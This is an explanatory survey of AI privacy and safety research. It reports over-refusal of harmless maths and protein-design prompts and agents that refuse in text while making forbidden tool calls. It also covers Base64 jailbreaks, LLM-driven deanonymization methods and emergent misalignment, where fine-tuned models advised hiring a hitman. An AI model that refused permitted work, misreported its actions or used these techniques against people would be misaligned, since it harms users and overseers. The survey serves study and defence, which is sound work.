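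Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, explain why differential privacy limits overfitting. If one training record is replaced with a new one and the model is retrained, differential privacy ensures that the model's expected loss on the old record hardly changes, even though that record is no longer in the training data. This holds for every record, so the model can't do much better on its training data than on new data.

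The gap is at most 0.105 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but the limit rises to 1.72 when $\varepsilon = 1$, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. So a value of $\varepsilon$ that gives a patient reasonable protection may provide no guarantee against overfitting. Dwork and colleagues also proved a stronger result for small $\varepsilon$ and large datasets. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and about 5,300 records, the gap has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.1.

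The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can overfit very little and still memorize. If it memorized 100 records out of a million, its average training loss could change by at most 0.0001, which no ordinary test would detect. Differential privacy protects each record, but a test on new data measures only an average, so good test results are no evidence that a model hasn't memorized someone's private information.

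### The smoker's insurance premium

Dwork uses the story of a smoker called Mary to illustrate what differential privacy does not protect against. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. They would have gone up even if she had stayed out of the study, so the harm came from the finding, not from her participation. The finding also helps her, because she joins a programme to give up smoking.

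Differential privacy permits this kind of harm by design. Nissim and colleagues argue that such risks are largely unavoidable, since nobody can stop other people from taking part in research. They add that the findings often benefit the same people, as in Mary's case.

The chest X-ray classifier that a company licensed to Hospital A has the same property. Even if the company trained it with a very small $\varepsilon$, a classifier that still worked would detect pneumonia in patients whose scans it had never seen, which is what the hospital bought it for. An employer who got hold of a job applicant's scan could use the classifier in the same way. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because it pushes training away from details of single patients and towards patterns that many patients share, and the employer needs only those patterns.

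### Personal facts in ordinary text

Research on this problem in large language models largely began with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). In one example, GPT-4 read a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn" and correctly concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight facts about each writer, such as age, income and location. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income.

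The models probably inferred these facts rather than recalling them. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found almost no memorized text beyond a few common links and quotations. Accuracy also rose with general ability, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest.

No Reddit user confirmed the answers behind the 85.5% figure. The researchers read the comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and kept the facts they were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4's score therefore measures agreement with careful human readers on facts that a reader could find. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, so GPT-4 would probably learn less about a typical user. The more important result is that the models did the work about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster than people.

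Removing obvious clues gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool deleted place names, ages, organizations and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. The tool worked best on facts stated outright, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. On facts that took a human reader more reasoning to find, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. Training models to refuse did not protect privacy any better at the time. Google's models refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, and Meta's never refused.

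### Identifying people behind pseudonyms

A person's city, age and job greatly narrow down who they could be. Researchers used Netflix film ratings and AOL search logs to identify people long before chatbots existed, but according to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), those attacks took expertise and a lot of manual work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make that expertise and work unnecessary. Their methods identified up to 68% of the people they looked for at 90% precision, meaning that nine out of ten proposed matches were right. The best method without language models identified almost nobody at that precision.

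Testing whether a model can identify anonymous users requires people whose identities are already known, so Lermen and colleagues used members of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles and checked whether a model could match the profiles to the LinkedIn pages. With 1,000 candidate accounts, it found 68.3% of the matches at 90% precision. With 89,000 candidates, it still found 55.2%, so the larger pool provided only modest protection.

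In a separate test, an AI agent with web access had to find the real names behind 338 forum profiles. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also tried the agent on real interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists it tried, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

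People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying hard to hide, so these rates are probably too high for people who are. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their harder tests gives an idea of the difference. They split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and matched them using only the films and what the users had written about them. The method found 8.5% of the matches at 90% precision. Its success seems to depend heavily on how much a person has written. It found 3.1% of the matches for users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

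Most of the tests also assumed that everyone had a matching account to find. In real life, many people don't, and each of them is a chance for a false match. If $\pi$ is the share of people who have a matching account, then

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+\pi f+(1-\pi)g}$$

where $t$ is the rate of correct matches among those people, $f$ is their rate of wrong matches, and $g$ is the rate at which the method proposes a match for people who have none. Suppose $t$ is 50%, $f$ is 5% and $g$ is 1%. If everyone has a matching account, precision is 91%. If one person in 100 has one, precision falls to 32%, and most of the people the method names are the wrong people.

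An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that this would still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. But that precision requires the method to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the people without an account. The test included only 5,000 such people, too few to establish an error rate that low even if the method made no mistakes on them. The evidence that the method works when most people have a match is much stronger.

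Restricting models is unlikely to prevent this. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method consists of summarizing text, searching for similar text and comparing the results, which are among the most common uses of language models. A developer could train a model to refuse when someone openly asks it to unmask a stranger, but not to refuse every summary. The researchers suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of their users' posts, which would make an attack harder without affecting what models can do.

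An agent may also identify someone during an ordinary data analysis, without anyone intending it. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* introduces a benchmark that includes this case.

### Assistants that hint at secrets

The attacker in these studies has to collect a person's writing first, but an AI assistant already has its user's private information and writes to other people on the user's behalf. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recipients of such messages could guess what the assistant hadn't told them.

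In one of their examples, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes. It never mentions diabetes, but it asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, so the travel coordinator at the user's workplace can guess the condition. Asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would have served the user just as well.

The benchmark gave five models the memories of invented users and had them answer routine requests. Each user had one sensitive fact about health, religion or money, and a separate model read each reply and guessed that fact. When instructed to protect privacy, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stated the fact outright in less than 1% of cases. The guessing model could still identify it within three tries in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16.2% for Sonnet 5.5. These rates exclude lucky guesses, which Huang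 and colleagues estimated from replies by models that had no sensitive memories.

The rates overstate the risk of a single message, because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. But people send far more than five messages. The privacy instructions did help. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 40.8% without them, and they barely lowered the share of tasks it completed correctly, from 95.1% to 94.8%. The remaining leaks come from the assistant's knowledge of what people with diabetes tend to need. An assistant without this knowledge would leak less, but it would also give diabetic users less useful advice.

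### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. The participants reacted with more curiosity and interest than distress, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of the uncomfortable inferences were wrong or misrepresented the person, while others were right but the person wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to know them.

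Participants, including those who said they cared strongly about privacy, were generally comfortable with the company that runs the chatbot using the inferences. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using them.

Eighteen people is a small sample, and people who agree to give researchers their chat history are probably more relaxed about privacy than most. They were also judging inferences made by a service they had chosen to use, unlike the Reddit users in the earlier studies, and people may react differently to inferences made by a stalker than to those made by a chatbot company. Still, the results suggest that a restriction in the model's weights suits this problem poorly. Removing a model's ability to infer a user's health would also prevent it from making that inference for the user, whereas a limit on who receives the inference can keep it from an advertiser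 and still let the user have it.

Some people may want to hide their identity from the chatbot company as well. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether sending prompts anonymously is enough to do this. One of its datasets contains 3,989 documents from 146 users of AI coding tools, with file paths and web addresses removed.

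### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request the erasure of their personal data, which the regulation defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Staufer traces this right to a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on search engines, and reports that Google now receives requests to remove about 47,000 web addresses a month. A search engine can comply fairly easily by deleting an entry from its index of pages. Erasing someone's data from a language model is harder, because whatever the model has stored about them is spread over weights that also hold everything else it has learned.

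Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. According to Staufer, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark argued that it doesn't, because the weights hold only statistical relationships between tokens. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected this as a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024, saying that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Developers have to assess whether someone could extract personal data from the model by means reasonably likely to be used. Staufer concludes that they should treat a model as processing personal data unless they can reliably rule out such extraction.

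The Board's approach seems the better one, because models differ so much in what they have memorized. It also makes whether a model legally counts as anonymous depend on evidence from attacks. A developer whose pretrained model withstands the best extraction attacks has a reasonable argument that the model is anonymous. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient notes would find this much harder to show. The argument can also fail later, since a new attack may recover data from a model that seemed safe at release.

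### What unlearning a person's data can achieve

To erase someone's data from a model, a developer first has to know what the model has stored. Staufer built the WikiMem dataset to measure this for individual people, using thousands of sentence templates for 243 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or blood type. The method fills in the true answer and a range of false ones, and counts a fact as learned if the model assigns the true version the highest probability.

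Some correct answers would be lucky guesses. A model may say that Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris only because her name sounds French. Staufer therefore subtracts the effect that similar names have. If $g(h,v)$ is how much naming person $h$ raises the log-probability of answer $v$, compared with a phrase such as "this person", the score is

$$s(h,v)=g(h,v)-\alpha\,\overline{g(\tilde h,v)}$$

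where the bar marks the average over people $\tilde h$ with similar names and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose de Beauvoir's name raises the log-probability of "Paris" by 3 and similar names raise it by 2. With $\alpha = 1$, only the remaining 1 counts as knowledge about her in particular. The correction is a rough way of separating memorization from inference inside one model.

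Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people and found that larger models had memorized more, and that the models had memorized more about people with a larger web presence. That is somewhat reassuring for private individuals, but a model that has little information about someone may make up an answer. Deleting training data can't correct an invented criminal record, because no training document contained it. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected, but correcting data in a model's weights would be just as hard for a developer as deleting it.

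The most reliable way to unlearn a person's data is to retrain the model without it. The new model can't have memorized anything from the deleted documents. But retraining for each request is far too expensive, and the developer has to find every document that mentions the person, including those that other people wrote. Differential privacy gets close to the same result in advance, because it makes the model nearly the same as one trained with any one record left out.

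Approximate unlearning is cheaper. The developer changes the existing weights so that the model stops giving the unwanted answers. Staufer notes that these methods have no provable guarantees, and that further training or cleverly worded prompts can often bring the information back. Attempts to remove dangerous skills have the same weakness. It is also hard to confirm that a fact is gone, because the model stores it together with related facts. A filter that blocks answers about a named person is simpler still and may prevent most of the practical harm. But the data stay in the weights, as with the song lyrics in the Munich case, so a filter can't satisfy a regulator who considers the weights personal data.

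Even perfect unlearning protects people only as much as leaving them out of the training data would have. Mary's insurer could still use the model to estimate her risk of cancer, and a model that had forgotten every comment by the driver in Melbourne could still infer the driver's location from a new one. An agent with web access could also look up the deleted facts if the original page is still online. The GDPR offers another way to deal with inference, because it defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, wherever it came from. An illness that an employer infers about a named job applicant is therefore personal data, and the applicant has rights against the employer even if the model's developer never had any data about the applicant.

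## What reinforcement learning from human feedback restricts, and what it leaves

A chatbot that declines to explain a poison usually has the knowledge to explain it. Its developer has trained it to refuse, in most cases with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a similar method. RLHF also makes answers clearer and more useful, and nobody designed it to limit generalization. But it is the restriction chatbot users encounter most often, and its mathematics shows quite precisely what it limits.

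### How RLHF works

A pretrained language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore first pay people to write good replies to sample requests, including refusals of harmful requests, and fine-tune the model on these replies. The result is the starting model for reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which assigns a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to each possible reply $y$ to a request $x$.

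People find it easier to compare two replies than to write one. In the next step, the starting model writes several replies to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give every reply a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts these choices:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ again converts a number to a probability. If two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time.

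The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. With no limit, training would find replies that the reward model overrates, such as long and flattering ones. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

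The KL divergence has the same form as the distillation loss, and it grows as the two models differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that GPT-4 builds on, was trained with this penalty and a term that rewarded it for still predicting ordinary pretraining text.

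This problem has an exact solution. For any single request, rearranging the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Training can't change $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two models are identical, so the best possible chatbot is $\pi^*$. Ideal RLHF therefore takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the reply's score, and rescales the results.

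### One harmful request

Suppose the starting model has only two possible replies to a harmful request, a refusal and a full answer, and gives each a probability of 50%. If the reward model scores the refusal higher by $5\beta$, the refusal becomes $e^5\approx148$ times as likely as the harmful answer, and the harmful answer's probability falls to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{5}}\approx 0.7\%$$

If the reward model gives both replies the same score, the two factors are equal and the harmful answer stays at 50%.

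The probability of the harmful answer never reaches zero, because no finite score can make its factor zero. A user who sends the same request 100 times has a 49% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once. The formula also doesn't make that answer worse. If several harmful answers have the same score, their relative probabilities don't change, so a user who gets past the refusal gets an answer as good as the starting model would have given. In terms of the earlier chest X-ray example, RLHF limits a disposition but leaves the capability in the weights.

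The starting probabilities matter as much as the scores. If a user words the request so that the starting model would comply 99.9% of the time, a score gap of $5\beta$ still leaves an 87% chance of the harmful answer. Wei and colleagues call such failures competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some requests make these aims conflict.

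The equal-score case shows that the restriction depends on how well the reward model generalizes. People can compare replies to only a limited number of requests, so the developer relies on the reward model for the rest. If it fails to identify an unusual request as harmful, it won't reliably score a refusal higher than a harmful reply. The formula is idealized because it treats each request separately. A real network uses the same weights for all requests, so training on some requests also changes the replies to others. Researchers have to measure how far refusal spreads this way.

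### How this differs from non-transferable learning

Like the objective for restricting generalization, the RLHF objective has one term that preserves ordinary performance and another that changes behaviour. The developer chooses how much weight to give each.

Non-transferable learning (NTL) and RLHF treat the restricted domain differently. NTL lowers the probability of the right answer until it reaches a cap, at about 1 in 22,000 in the settings Wang and colleagues used. The penalty in RLHF also applies to harmful requests, where it pulls the chatbot back towards the starting model's harmful answers. In the example, the penalty balances the reward score when the harmful answer has a probability of about 1 in 149, and reaching 1 in 22,000 would take a score gap of $10\beta$. NTL also pushes the internal features of the two domains apart, while RLHF scores only the replies. A low probability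 doesn't prove that an ability is gone under either method, even if NTL looks more thorough. A little retraining restored much of the restricted accuracy in NTL's image classifiers.

Hong and colleagues write that defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer's training data undo a chatbot's refusals, are variants of NTL. They say a developer can treat the alignment data as the source domain and the harmful data as the restricted domain, and apply any existing NTL method. This describes one goal of a company that sells fine-tuning well, which is to let customers teach a chatbot harmless tasks but not harmful ones. SOPHON already has a similar goal for image models.

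The analogy fails for refusal itself, because NTL is meant to stop an ability from generalizing, while refusal has to generalize as widely as a chatbot's other abilities. An NTL classifier only has to do badly in the restricted domain, so random guesses are good enough. A chatbot has to recognize harmful requests and refuse them, which is a skill, and it needs that skill in every language, format and setting in which it can do harm, including many that its developer never tested.

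Source-only NTL does restrict a model on unseen data, because it makes the model fail on everything outside its source domain. That may suit a classifier licensed to one hospital, but a general-purpose chatbot that failed on every unfamiliar request would be useless. The boundary between permitted and restricted inputs is also harder for a chatbot to learn. Scans carry visible traces of the hospital they came from, while a harmful request and a harmless one can share nearly all their words. Hong and colleagues don't test the claim in their benchmark, which covers only image classifiers, and 10 of the 11 methods they summarize are for images.

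### Abilities that safety training did not cover

Wei and colleagues gave an early explanation of why refusal sometimes fails to generalize. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is more varied, so a model acquires abilities that safety training does not cover. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model can follow it but has not learned to refuse it, a failure they call mismatched generalization.

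Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They took 32 harmful prompts based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the prompts and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. When they encoded the prompts in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied with only 3%, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 but not to reliably refuse harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem alone, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

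The researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained these models, so their explanation is a hypothesis that fits the results. Developers have also had more than three years to add examples of this kind to their training data. Adding them works, but perhaps only for the cases they cover. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it, but other kinds of attack still succeeded.

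Wei and colleagues listed other likely gaps, including unusual output formats such as JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. This gap has since become a practical concern because AI agents act by producing structured output.

### From refusing in chat to acting through tools

An agent acts by writing tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out, such as a request for a patient's record. To refuse, the model must avoid writing the command, whatever it tells the user.

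Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in six fields such as finance and education. Models sometimes refused a request in their text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document. Even when the instructions told models to check that each action was authorized, they refused in text while making a forbidden call 219 times in about 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call alongside 79.3% of its refusals, compared with 7.2% for Claude.

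Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the researchers graded only the final message. A model that looked up the records, noticed the problem and then declined to share them counted as a mismatch. Most of the scenarios also used known tricks for getting around refusals. Claude's overall lead came mainly from using tools less. With neutral instructions, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, against 21–33% for the others, but it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24%.

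A more direct test compares the same request with and without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 2,304 prompts written in matched sets. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. These two models had refused similar shares in chat, 67% and 75%, so a model's chat refusals were a poor guide to its behavior with tools. Command R's 10% isn't very reassuring, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

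The prompts in that test changed along with the tools, because the agent versions named specific functions. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by keeping the harmful request the same and changing the setting one step at a time. They tested eight open-weight models, five of which appear here.

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Told to act as an agent, no tools (%) | Tools visible, told to answer in words (%) | Told to use the tool (%) |
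|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

All eight models refused less often in tool use than in chat, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Telling a model to act as an agent made little difference, but showing it the relevant tools lowered refusals in every model. The true drop may be larger, because the researchers checked only for calls to the harmful functions in the tool conditions, so a model that was confused by the tools would count as refusing.

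*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a test of 72 models on harmful instructions for medical robots, suggests that having to produce structured commands may itself weaken refusals. The table suggests this is only part of the explanation, since refusals had already fallen among models told to answer in words.

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity to find out why. The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones both in chat and with tools, but with tools the signal of harm had to be much stronger before a model refused. Gupta and colleagues found a similar signal that was weaker with tools in four of their five models. The two findings are compatible, because a weaker signal can still be readable. But the weak signal explains only part of the failure. When Gupta and colleagues restored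 it to its chat level, unsafe calls fell by between 13% and 24% in three models and by 34% in a fourth. They fell by 90% in the fifth, mostly because that model stopped calling tools.

Another possible cause is that the original request gets buried under tool results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that work with images refused less on three safety benchmarks when they used tools, and that repeating the original request and image just before the final answer partly restored their refusals. Explicit safety instructions also helped in the tests by Gupta and colleagues, cutting the rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

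### From chat to robot arms

Language models can also control robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in a pot of water. They first asked the models for written instructions, then had them attempt the tasks with a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the time in text. In a simulation, they refused 25% of the time when they wrote code for the robot, and 19% when they saw camera images and moved the grippers themselves. Six of the models then controlled the grippers of a real robot and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all the written requests but never refused when controlling the real robot.

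Missing information doesn't explain the difference. In one version of the text test, the researchers told each model that it controlled a robot, listed the objects and asked for a plan. The models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 cases. When they had the same list and actually controlled the simulated grippers, they never refused it.

The robot results are less clearly a failure of refusal training. Most of the tasks sound ordinary, and the danger is apparent only if the model works out what will happen. In 174 runs on the real robot in which models went along with the burner task, none mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mention these hazards in text. The models had the relevant knowledge but apparently did not apply it, so nothing prompted a refusal. In the tool studies, by contrast, a signal of harm was present inside the model and it still didn't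 refuse. More refusal training might fix the tool problem but do little for the burner task.

Refusals increased on one task, which asked the robot to stab "the thing that's not the bread", a baby doll. Both Claude models complied every time a user asked for instructions in text. On the real robot, the four models other than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, including both Claude models, refused 70 of 78 trials, often because they thought the doll might be a real baby. Stabbing a doll harms nobody, so whether these refusals were good behaviour depends on how cautious a robot should be when it isn't sure. The study used only one wording for each task, and another language model graded the simulated runs, so the overall fall in refusals is much better established than the rate for any single task.

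### Refusals that spread too far

Claude v1.3 had learned to refuse harmful role play so thoroughly that it also refused a harmless request in the same format, a failure researchers call over-refusal. The RLHF formula allows over-refusal as easily as missed refusals. If the reward model scores a refusal $5\beta$ higher than an answer because a harmless request resembles a harmful one, a chatbot that refused that request 50% of the time before RLHF will refuse it 99.3% of the time afterward.

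Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain where the resemblance comes from. In one example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training a model to refuse the whole request also links refusal to "Can you help me" and "create a video". To test this, they removed the harmful parts from training requests. A small Llama 3 model that started without safeguards refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests before safety training and 71.4% afterwards. When they reworded the requests to be less like the originals, refusals fell to 45.4%.

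They also found that the choice of harmless training examples matters more than the number. When they trained the model on refusals together with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, it went from refusing no school maths problems to refusing 95.75% of them. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, it refused 0.99% of the maths problems. On three tests of harmful requests, however, this model complied with 2–8%, compared with at most 1.4% after training on ordinary instructions and at least 80% before any safety training. It also refused 59% of the prompts in the hardest test of over-refusal, up from 17% originally. The researchers trained directly on written refusals instead of using a human-preference reward model, and they counted refusals by looking for keywords. No popular chatbot refuses nearly all maths problems, so the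 experiment is better evidence of how the error arises than of how common it is.

In everyday use, over-refusal now seems fairly rare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have deserved a refusal, so the refusal rates for harmless prompts are probably lower.

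Researchers also test for over-refusal, using harmless prompts that look dangerous. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, 5,914 of them harmless. The classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, so they can provide little new information about current models. Developers may have fixed the specific mistakes these tests cover without solving the general problem. A low refusal rate on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely over-refuses.

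Biologists have more reason than most users to complain about refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, in matched groups of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Models refused more often when the target was dangerous, but they also refused some prompts about harmless targets. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall rate, so it must have refused most of the prompts about ordinary human proteins, which made up a third of the set. Some of the refusals came from filters on the provider's servers, so they don't show what the model had learned. The effect on a researcher is the same either way, and it can be severe when a model runs a series of steps, because one refusal stops the rest.

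The study also ranks models by the difference between their refusal rates for dangerous and harmless targets. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of 1. The ranking is debatable, because it gives credit for refusing legitimate research. One of the "dangerous" prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards a treatment. The researchers therefore wrote a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts. Eight models refused at least 95% of these, while three refused almost none.

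A model that often refuses is not necessarily safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 mostly older open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones ($r=-0.032$). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, compared with 0.8% and 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B. With only 21 models, the data are compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

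A developer adjusting one model can still face a trade-off. When Gupta and colleagues artificially strengthened the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B, its rate of unsafe tool calls fell from 54% to 24%, but its use of tools for harmless requests also fell, from 66% to 48%. The comparison between models suggests that better training can reduce both unsafe tool calls and failures to help with harmless requests, while making a finished model more inclined to refuse tends to reduce the first and increase the second.

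## Training that generalizes in unintended ways

Over-refusal is a mild example of training that affects more behavior than the developer intended. In a much worse example, called emergent misalignment, a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on one narrow task and the chatbot then gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. The developer's own training causes this, so it requires no attacker or ill-intentioned user.

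### From insecure code to hitmen

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained only code with a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when the researchers asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. It told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Other answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

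The researchers also trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, another learned to comply with harmful requests, and the third learned from the same insecure code, but in response to users who asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None became misaligned in the same way. The third control is the most informative because it learned to write the same code. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the replies matters more than their content.

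The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so this is a different failure from losing the refusals that RLHF teaches. A safety test that only counts refusals would miss it. The effect also appeared in a pretrained model with no alignment training.

The 20% figure is a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use, because the measured rate depends on the test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 65% for GPT-4o when the questions resemble programming tasks. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that just making the questions longer changes the rate substantially.

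### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The best-supported explanation comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, some of which match concepts that people recognize. They searched 2.1 million features for those that training had strengthened, then turned these up or down to see how the model's behavior changed.

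The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Training a model on insecure code may make it malicious more broadly because it learned in pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. A villain would hand over insecure code without a warning, so strengthening the model's tendency to imitate villains lowers the training loss. That tendency also leads to bad advice on other subjects, such as marriage. Training could in principle make the model malicious only about code, but Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues which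 found that this takes a larger change to the weights than making it malicious in general.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. A single score per answer carries very little information, so the model probably already had the persona and training only had to select it.

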